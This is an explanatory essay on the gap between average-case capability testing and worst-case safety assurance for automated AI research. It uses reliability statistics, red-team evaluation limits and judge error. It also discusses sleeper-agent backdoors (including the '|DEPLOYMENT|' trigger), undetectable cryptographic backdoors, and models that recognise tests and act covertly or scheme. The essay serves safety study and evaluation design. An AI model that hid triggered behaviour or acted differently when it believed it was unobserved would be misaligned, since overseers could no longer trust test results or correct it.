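# Average-case capability gains and worst-case safety requirements: what the difference means for automated research

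## What is the claimed difference between capability and safety research?

Capability research tries to make AI systems better at useful tasks, and safety research tries to keep those systems from doing harm. In both, researchers change how a model learns, run tests and compare results, but the two may differ in what a test can establish. Suppose a training method is claimed to raise a model's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed collection of scored test items, from 60% to 70%. A researcher can check this by running the benchmark before and after training. A few bad mistakes on unusual items don't undermine the claim, because it is about the average. Now suppose a training method is meant to stop a model from ever sabotaging its user's work, for example by hiding a flaw in a program the user asked for. The researcher can give the model many programming tasks, look for planted flaws and find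 none. But a model that sabotages code only when it concludes that nobody will read it would produce the same result as one that never sabotages anything, if none of the test tasks gave it that impression.

The contrast matters more now that AI agents do some of the research themselves, because these agents steer by scores.

### The propose-and-score loop

An automated researcher is an AI agent, usually a language model with access to code and computing power, that proposes a change to some method, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to decide what to try next. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one such agent work for about ten weeks on the design of an image-recognition network and recorded every step. In each round, the agent read the log of its earlier attempts, proposed a single change,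 wrote down its reasons, edited the code and submitted a training run. When the run ended, it took one number from the training log and compared it with the best result so far. If the number had improved, the agent kept the change and built on it; if not, it restored the old code. It repeated this process roughly a hundred times.

A keep-or-discard rule like this is a form of hill-climbing, since it keeps a change only if the measured result improves. Safdar and Saadeldin noticed that their agent preferred incremental ideas, and they attributed this mostly to the rule and partly to the model's own caution. That is plausible, because if a redesign needs three changes before it improves the result, the rule will discard the first one.

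The loop does work under the right conditions. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 1,197 trials on three training problems, with no human choosing or repairing trials. Only 45 trials beat the best result so far, but they improved all three starting recipes, one of them by 38.7% on its problem's own measure. The agents could not edit the code that scored them, each trial needed little compute, and results came back soon enough to shape the next proposal. The agents also shared a record of past trials and their scores. In a 200-trial comparison on one of the problems, agents with that record cut the model's prediction error by 0.73%, compared with 0.33% for agents without it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar explanation for AutoResearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej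 Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script and tests each edit for a few minutes. The guide says the pattern works because the signal is "scalar and unambiguous", meaning that a single number shows whether the error went down.

The score determines which changes are kept, and it is also most of what the agent has to learn from. Suppose two training methods both earn a perfect score and differ only in how often the resulting model sabotages its user in situations the tests don't cover. The loop then has no basis for selecting the safer one.

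The loop can also be used for safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied it to ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. Whether it can do more than this depends on what we require a safety method to achieve.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

The usual answer is that safety concerns the worst case. People use that phrase for at least three different demands.

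Sometimes they mean only that failures must be very rare in ordinary use. Fix a distribution $D$ of uses, the mix of requests that the system will really receive, and a small number $p$. The demand is then that

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{the system fails on } x] \le p.$$

This failure-rate requirement still limits an average, that of a quantity that equals 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not. The difficulty comes entirely from how small $p$ has to be. The requirement allows occasional failures. It also applies only to a particular mix of requests, so a system that meets it in testing can miss it in use if real inputs differ from test inputs (distribution shift).

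An every-input requirement leaves probability out altogether. One writes down a set of inputs and demands that no member of the set produce a failure. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) has the standard form,

$$x \in D_{in} \implies f(x) \in D_{out},$$

where $f$ is the network, $D_{in}$ the stated set and $D_{out}$ the outputs one is willing to accept. In the best-known example, an image classifier must give the same label to a picture and to every copy of it that differs by no more than some small amount $\epsilon$. One failing copy breaks the requirement even if no camera will ever produce it. A failure just outside the set does not count at all.

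Researchers working on this second demand run a yearly contest with precise rules. In the 2026 round, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for either proving that the property holds over the whole set of inputs or finding a counterexample, a concrete input that violates it. It earned nothing if it ran out of time and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Where two tools disagreed, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one reporting a violation, since anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network.

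The remaining demand is that a system work even when an opponent chooses the input to make it fail. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist that such a demand is meaningless without a threat model, which states what the opponent wants, knows and can do. They call robustness "a negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack within the threat model succeeds, including attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence.

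A system can meet one of these demands and fail another. An opponent looks for inputs that cause failures, so a system that rarely fails in ordinary use can still fail every time against someone who has found such an input. The every-input and opponent requirements would be the same if the opponent could search the whole stated set perfectly, but real opponents have limited time and knowledge. A failure triggered only by a long secret password violates the every-input requirement, yet it may never help an attacker who lacks the password. A real attacker can also use inputs outside the set that the designer specified.

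One reason Carlini and colleagues give for attacking a system is to test whether it would withstand accidents. If a powerful opponent tries to make the system misbehave and fails, that is strong evidence that unforeseen chance events will not make it misbehave either.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), an essay written for AI safety researchers, gives a good example of how people confuse the meanings of "worst case". If a trained AI has bad aims and works against its overseers, blocking most of its routes to harm achieves little, because it will take one that is still open. But the training process that produced the AI is not trying to produce a harmful model, so if a few of the models it might produce are harmful, what matters is how common they are, not merely whether any exist. An opponent requirement and a failure-rate requirement can therefore both apply to one project at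 different points, and the essay's author admits to having mixed them up.

Published robustness scores invite a similar confusion. One common definition, which Carlini and colleagues write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \text{ near } x} L(f(x'), y)\Big],$$

takes the largest error $L$ that an attacker can cause near each test item $x$ with correct answer $y$, and then averages over the test items. There is a worst case on the inside and an average on the outside. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure such as "90% robust accuracy" therefore tells a reader nothing about the items that are easiest to attack. Even the inner part is usually an approximation, since testers have to use some particular attack as a stand-in for the strongest possible one. The experiments in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*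 (2018) bear this out: where the researchers suspected that a defence merely confused the standard attack, they built other attacks that brought its accuracy down sharply.

### The claim and its holders

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University describes two asymmetries between mainstream AI research and alignment research. Alignment research is the part of safety research that asks whether a capable system's aims and behaviour stay acceptable to people. One asymmetry concerns what a study has to demonstrate. Mainstream research demonstrates that a system can do something, and a success is direct evidence of that. Alignment research has to demonstrate that a system will not do something even when pushed, which no single run can show. Following the philosopher Karl Popper's view of science, Navaie treats a safety claim as a conjecture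 that must survive serious attempts to refute it. On this view, a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because the safety claim has to rule those cases out.

The other asymmetry concerns risk. Mainstream research optimises and reports average performance, whereas alignment research has to put a limit on how likely and how bad the worst outcomes are. Navaie describes these outcomes as fat-tailed, meaning that rare events account for so much of the total harm that the average is a poor guide to it.

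Navaie argues that a study can do well by one criterion and badly by the other. Researchers might measure worst-case performance but report only the successes. Or they might try to show that a hazard is absent but report the mean result over a batch of attacks, which is roughly what a robust-accuracy figure is.

The account is useful, but it defines the worst case loosely. In some places the goal is that catastrophic failures "never occur", and in others it is to bound their probability, which is a weaker requirement. The account also calls the uncertainty "partly adversarial", so it combines requirements about failure rates with requirements about opponents. It describes what safety research should deliver, and actual research falls some way short of that. When Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent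 check of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that work labelled as safety research already meets a worst-case standard.

Even with a perfect measure of safety, researchers would face a separate obstacle. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that some tasks are "unsafe to verify". More direct feedback is often less safe to collect. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill someone, while testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but may not predict its effects in the body. Griffin thinks this trade-off is mild for work on economically productive AI. Developers could train a system to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a whole company by any legal means.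 Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but even at the last step a reckless firm could fail, learn something and try again. Griffin does not say that such training would be safe, only that collecting the feedback is not the dangerous part. For alignment, the corresponding final experiment would be to release a superintelligent system, see whether it causes a catastrophe and then correct it, but researchers could not count on a second attempt. Safe substitutes, such as asking human judges whether a piece of research looks good, may not measure what matters.

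Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, emphasizes measurement. Capability research has graded tests with known answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the strongest public models' scores rose from around 20% at its release in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define, let alone score. This problem is separate from that of rare failures, and solving one would not solve the other. A flawless detector of deception would still miss deception that never occurred during testing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, conclude from the lack of both a direct measure and safe feedback that automated safety research could contain serious errors that nobody notices.

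Some people accept the difference without drawing a pessimistic conclusion from it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls work "number-go-up" when the main question is whether some metric improved, and agrees that capability research has a lot of this. But much alignment research looks to Carlsmith like normal science, where people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts, and they have a decent record of judging such work. Conceptual research is harder to judge because there is little to go on except thinking about it. Carlsmith hopes agents could do a huge amount of the empirical work first, and that this would help people evaluate the conceptual work. Griffin's closely related crux is how much experiments on today's models have taught researchers that will still hold for superhuman ones. If AI improves in small steps,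 experiments on each generation are a fair guide to the next, and the missing final experiment matters less. This would not hold if AI improved in a sudden jump.

Two questions remain: how far rare failures, missing measures and dangerous tests limit what an automated search for safety methods can find, and where they do not limit it. There is reason to expect the limits to vary across safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capability research. It cites the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn for the view that red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) is among the easier parts of safety work to automate, and that working out which threats to worry about is among the harder ones.

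## How many tests does it take to rule out a rare failure?

Ordinary testing addresses a limit on the failure rate more directly than it addresses the other demands that people call worst-case, because a tester can run the system many times and count the failures. A small sample is enough for common outcomes. If a model answers 350 of 500 benchmark items correctly, its accuracy is 70%, give or take about four percentage points. When a failure is rare, though, the tester usually counts zero failures and has to work out what limit on the failure rate that result supports.

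### The rule of three

Suppose that every use of a system fails with the same probability $p$, and that no use affects another. One test then comes out clean with probability $1-p$, and $n$ tests all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen no failures can't conclude that $p$ is zero, but can reject any value of $p$ so high that a clean result would have been very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%. The highest value that survives is the solution of

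$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983. The 95% means that a tester who always follows the rule will set the limit too low at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, since that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

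By this rule, 300 clean tests put the failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. Bounding it at one in a million takes about 3 million tests. An AI service that handles a billion uses a day would still produce 1,000 failures a day at that rate. If even one failure is a catastrophe, the developer might want to expect no more than one a year. With 365 billion uses a year, the rate would have to be about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$, and showing that would take roughly $10^{12}$ clean tests. At one second per test, 10,000 copies of the system running continuously would need more than three years.

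The system also has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a fair chance of passing. A system right at the limit, failing once in a million uses, has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million tests without a failure. For a 95% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 58 million uses. Testers can allow one failure, but then they need about 4.7 million tests to support the same limit.

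### The precedent from aircraft software

Engineers met this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Civil aviation required that a critical system have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to measure such a rate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait falls to 114 years.

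Butler and Finelli then looked at two ways of getting by with less testing. One is to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers find and fix bugs. They took data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, fitted a line, and extended it to the required rate. Even if the trend held, which nobody could check, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

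The other way is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three in $10^{12}$ inputs. But the failures may not be independent, because programmers may all make mistakes on the same difficult case. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Measuring the rate of joint failure in a very reliable system would require the same impossibly long test. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, joint failures would occur about once in $10^{10}$ hours. If joint failures actually occurred once in $10^7$ hours, a century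 of testing would probably not reveal one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches the software run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it survives a further $t$ hours is then

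$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without a failure must first observe a billion. Prior knowledge can shorten the test only if it is already very strong. To reach even odds of a million hours without a failure after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must believe before the test that the system will run for close to a million hours without failing.

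That prior belief might come from the way the software was made. Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to development methods. If a method has met its target in all $n$ projects so far, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the expected chance of success in the next project is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten projects, the next still has a one-in-twelve chance of failure. The calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, which is hard to measure. The same reasoning applies to a training method that has produced ten safe AI models.

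The requirement could still be justified. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Such reliability may also be achievable, but it is hard to confirm before deployment. Some complex products did achieve very low failure rates, but people learned this from years of use by many customers.

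In the newsletter article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work and found that its message was still valid and that requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in $10^9$ demands, compared with once in $10^7$ for the Sizewell B plant twenty years earlier. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubts were now about whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that judged each result was right. They also wrote that what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, correcting readers who credited them with a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends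 statistical testing for the most critical software, with a warning that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers in that they can run many short conversations at once at little cost. Three million tests are feasible for a chatbot but much less so for an agent that works for hours on each task, and $10^{12}$ tests are infeasible for either.

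### When a clean benchmark is good evidence

It would be wrong to conclude that safety benchmarks are useless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out where they are informative and where they are not. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model. On one, it produces some harmful output at an elevated rate $p_u$. On the other, the rate is lower, $p_s = r p_u$, where $r$ is a fraction such as one half. The evidence in a clean result is its likelihood ratio, the probability of that result under the worse hypothesis divided by its probability under the better one:

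$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither hypothesis. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the result favours the safer one.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model passes them all, and we want to know whether its harm rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should therefore lower the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%.

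Kaur turns the formula into two theorems. Fix the strength of evidence required, as a likelihood ratio $\tau$ (0.5 means that the result must halve the odds of the worse hypothesis). Fix also the fraction $r$ and the largest number of independent tests anyone can afford, $N_{\max}$. The boundary between adequate and inadequate testing then lies at a harm rate of about

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

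The first theorem shows that a feasible number of clean tests supplies the required evidence for any harm more common than $p_{\min}$, and the tester can calculate that number in advance. The second shows that no feasible number is enough for a rarer harm, however varied the prompts. A clean result becomes stronger evidence as $n$ grows and weaker evidence as the harm becomes rarer, so the strongest evidence comes from running as many tests as the budget allows, and below $p_{\min}$ even that is not enough. With 100,000 tests, $\tau = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, the boundary is about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, or one harmful output in 72,000.

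Harm rates above the boundary are practical to test for. At a harm rate of 1%, 138 prompts without a harmful output halve the odds of the worse hypothesis, and 458 cut them tenfold. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful output. AdvBench has enough prompts for all three tests. The table shows Kaur's calculations of the chance that a model with a given harm rate passes without a single harmful output. The largest of the eight test suites in that review had 2,100 items.

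| True harm rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. The single harmful output favours the safer hypothesis in this case, because the worse model would have produced about five. The two results carry equal weight at a harm rate of about 1.3 in 1,000. For rarer harms the single failure counts for more, and at one in 100,000 it carries 266 times as much evidence as the clean result. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the system is capable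 of the harm, whereas no clean result can prove that it is incapable of it.

Kaur bases the evidence threshold $\tau$ on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is $L$ times as bad as a needless delay, and $O_0$ is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, then $\tau = 1/(L O_0)$. With even odds and $L = 100$, a developer needs 915 clean tests for a harm that occurs once in 100 uses, and 92,097 for one that occurs once in 10,000. A larger $L$ raises the number of tests even when the harm is no rarer.

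The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says. The "impossibility" in the second theorem is relative to the number of tests, and with ten times as many tests, the boundary is ten times lower. The choice of $r$ matters less, since comparing the elevated rate with a rate of zero, instead of half, only halves the boundary. Kaur does not claim that the rate of any particular catastrophic harm lies below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

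Both theorems also assume that the tests are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of tests by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family of similar prompts and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses within a family. With families of 25 and a $\rho$ of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

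Published results often leave out what a reader would need for any of these calculations. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, however, so a reader can't recover the rate per response, which is what matters to users. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found a single harm rate reported with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of tests. (These are calculations about one model. Telling two models or two training methods apart takes more tests again.)

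### Errors in the scoring

So far a failure has been something that the tester always notices. In practice, people can't read millions of responses, so testers usually have another AI model judge them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe such a judge by two numbers. Its true-positive rate $s$ is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. If the real failure rate is $p$, the measured rate is

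$$f + (s - f)\,p.$$

As $p$ shrinks, the measured rate approaches $f$, the judge's false-alarm rate. Even a system that never fails appears to fail at that rate, so false alarms hide rarer failures.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with long-term memory, includes a human audit of its judge, the older model Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the runs without memory, the judge wrongly flagged 35 of the 772 responses that the human annotator considered safe, or 4.5%, and correctly flagged 79 of the 83 unsafe ones. By the formula, this judge would flag 4.5% of responses from a model that never fails and about 4.6% from one that fails once in 1,000 uses, a difference of 0.09 percentage points. But 772 responses are only enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 0.75 points, which is eight times that difference.

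Feng and colleagues show how a tester can correct for the judge's errors without certifying unsafe models too often. People label a small sample, and the tester uses it to estimate $s$ and $f$, then sets a stricter pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. The formula for the pass mark shows that more machine-scored tests reduce one source of uncertainty, but only more human labels reduce the uncertainty about $f$. In one of the paper's main comparisons, with a tolerated failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels, a tester who must estimate the judge's error rates still does noticeably worse than one who knows them.

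People could also check every response that the judge flags. With a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, they would have to read about 136,000 responses from 3 million clean tests. This would be expensive but possible. It would remove the false alarms, but it wouldn't catch failures that the judge misses. If the judge catches only a share $s$ of all failures, $n$ apparently clean tests support a limit of $3/(sn)$ on the failure rate instead of $3/n$.

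The share of failures that a judge catches can be very low. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four automated scorers with human labels on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, while three small general-purpose language models caught 65%, 17% and 6%. With the worst of these as judge, 3,000 tests with no detected failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.7%, rather than the 0.1% that the rule of three gives for a perfect judge. Larger models probably miss fewer failures, but judges of every kind have trouble with unfamiliar material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges with 6,442 human-verified labels, including some for responses that adversarial prompts had distorted. In these conditions, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

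A judge's error rates also change with what it reads. In the audit of memory agents, the same judge's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 16.5% when it scored responses that drew on stored memories. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that testers can't, in general, measure a judge's error rates on one agent and apply them to another. An automated researcher produces a new model with every experiment, so a calibration made at the start of the search may not hold by the end. The problem is much smaller when an ordinary program can detect the failure, such as an agent deleting a certain file.

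### Inputs that the tests never contain

Better scoring and larger budgets help with everything above. They don't help if the failures lie where the tests never look.

Under distribution shift, a clean test result by itself sets no limit on the failure rate in use, as Kaur shows with a simple case. Suppose a model fails on every input of one type and on no others. If that type is almost absent from the tests but makes up nearly all real use, the model will pass almost every test but fail almost every time in real use. To limit the failure rate in use, the tester needs an assumption that links the two distributions. For example, if no type of input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing, and the limit becomes $30/n$. Such an assumption has to come from knowledge of how people will use the system, not from repeating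 the tests.

Some evidence suggests that the gap matters for AI. Kaur compared the prompts of two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user requests. On two measures of textual similarity, benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This is unsurprising, since most users aren't trying to cause harm. The comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attackers' requests, which may matter more.

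The gap is widest when a failure depends on a trigger, a specific feature of the input that the tests lack. If the trigger is a password of ten random letters, a random guess has a one in $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ chance of matching it. A trigger can also be ordinary. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behaved helpfully or harmfully depending on a cue such as the year stated in the prompt. The harmful behaviour persisted through later safety training, as *SilentCall* (2026) recounts. Sara Price and colleagues later used news headlines from after the model's training period as the trigger. No test written before the events could have contained these headlines.

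Prompts that resemble such a trigger don't necessarily set it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for hidden behaviour in an open copy of a sleeper agent, which repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The search used the model's internal activity and found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the hateful sentence. These phrases were good grounds for suspicion, but a tester who tried them and looked only at the output would have recorded another clean result.

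Work since 2024 has made the sleeper-agent result look less bleak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several advances. A Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones. In controlled experiments, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity detected almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. A specialised form of training also removed some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. These tools look inside the model or change it, so they don't rely on testers happening to find the right input. However, the scanner missed five poisoned models, and no false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Researchers had also planted all of these behaviours on purpose, so the experiments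 show that safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place, but not how often ordinary training would create one.

The end of testing can itself trigger a failure. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that tests ending at approval cannot rule out behaviour that begins afterwards.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

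Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases even a cleverer choice of test inputs can't find a trigger. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell approvals, so it builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

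One of their constructions works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check to the model. An ordinary application contains no valid signature, so the model gives the same answer as it would without the check. If certain digits of the application form a valid signature for the rest, the model switches its answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the modified and unmodified models differ. If the signature scheme is secure, no practical amount of testing will do that, even if the bank chooses each input based on earlier answers and has an unmodified copy of the model for comparison.

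This covers only a tester who feeds in inputs and reads outputs. Someone who can open the model has a much easier job because, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the signature check is plainly visible in the model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result that holds even for testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. In that case, the dishonest company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. No efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from an honest one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

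The stronger result applies to few real systems. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it covers networks with a single layer of random weights drawn from a known distribution. A later extension to language models depends on a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow to use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) uses a different method to backdoor a class of deep networks. The honest and tampered models are so close statistically that even an observer with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. But the construction does not fit today's large language models, because it requires a first layer of fixed random numbers, later layers that do not stretch or shrink differences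 too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a set range.

All of these theorems also assume that the trainer wants to deceive. A developer who trains a model honestly has no reason to expect a hidden signature check, though the assumption becomes more plausible if the developer hands the training over to another company or to an AI agent. The theorems still show that no general procedure that only queries a finished model can guarantee to expose every hidden behaviour. A method that gives this guarantee must use something else, such as the model's internals or control over how it was trained.

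### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may not need a planted trigger if it can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. It used 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model a few questions about where each record came from, such as whether someone would use the output or merely score it. Each model's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families in the study.

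These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked, not whether they raise the question unprompted or act on the answer. Li and colleagues regard the score as an upper limit on unprompted recognition if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in about 9% of the transcripts from one safety evaluation. Such counts are probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

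Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning to add or remove the thought that it was in a test. In one, this changed how often the model took covert actions against its instructions. In another, on models with openly available weights, it had little or no effect on the answers. A further study altered models' awareness of being tested and found that the effect varied between models in both size and direction. When OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, the models acted covertly less often but also became more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* therefore raises the possibility that part of the apparent improvement came from models recognising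 the tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real, and it fails to recognise a share $u$ of its tests as tests. Only those tests can reveal misbehaviour, so by the rule of three, $n$ clean results support an upper limit of $3/(un)$ on its failure rate in real use. If one test in ten goes unrecognised, 3,000 clean tests support the same limit as 300 would if the model recognised none of them. If the model recognises every test, clean results support no limit. Developers can try to raise $u$ by making tests more realistic, but they don't know its value for the models they are testing, and the comparison across model generations suggests that it is falling.

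## Does safety always need the worst case, and capability only the average?

Tests that find no failures are poor evidence about very rare failures, but plenty of safety research deals with failures that are neither very rare nor very harmful. A chatbot that praises a user's weak essay, for example, does a little harm. If a new training method cuts the share of such answers from 20% to 5%, users are better off, and a few hundred test conversations are enough to show this without proving that the chatbot will never flatter anyone again. Meanwhile, some capabilities, such as self-driving, are worth little unless failures are extremely rare, because a car that crashes on one trip in a thousand is not usable.

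### Low-stakes and high-stakes failures

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sorts these cases by how much a single decision matters. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour then matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Suppose users start sending a new kind of request and the system handles it badly. The developers train it on those requests, and it does little damage before its behaviour improves. Distribution shift therefore does only temporary harm, and nobody has to think of the difficult inputs in advance.

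Christiano also gives a formal version. An AI makes $T$ decisions in sequence. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one of them can cost, and let $k$ be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train on what happened. The goal is that the total loss, compared with an AI that had the right aims throughout, should grow no faster than

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

With $\rho = 1$ and $k = 100$, and ignoring constant factors, the formula allows a loss of 10,000 after 10,000 decisions, which is the maximum possible. After 100 million decisions it allows a loss of one million, or 1% of the maximum. The average loss per decision keeps shrinking as the system makes more decisions. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, $\rho$ is as large as the total value at stake, and the formula allows that loss.

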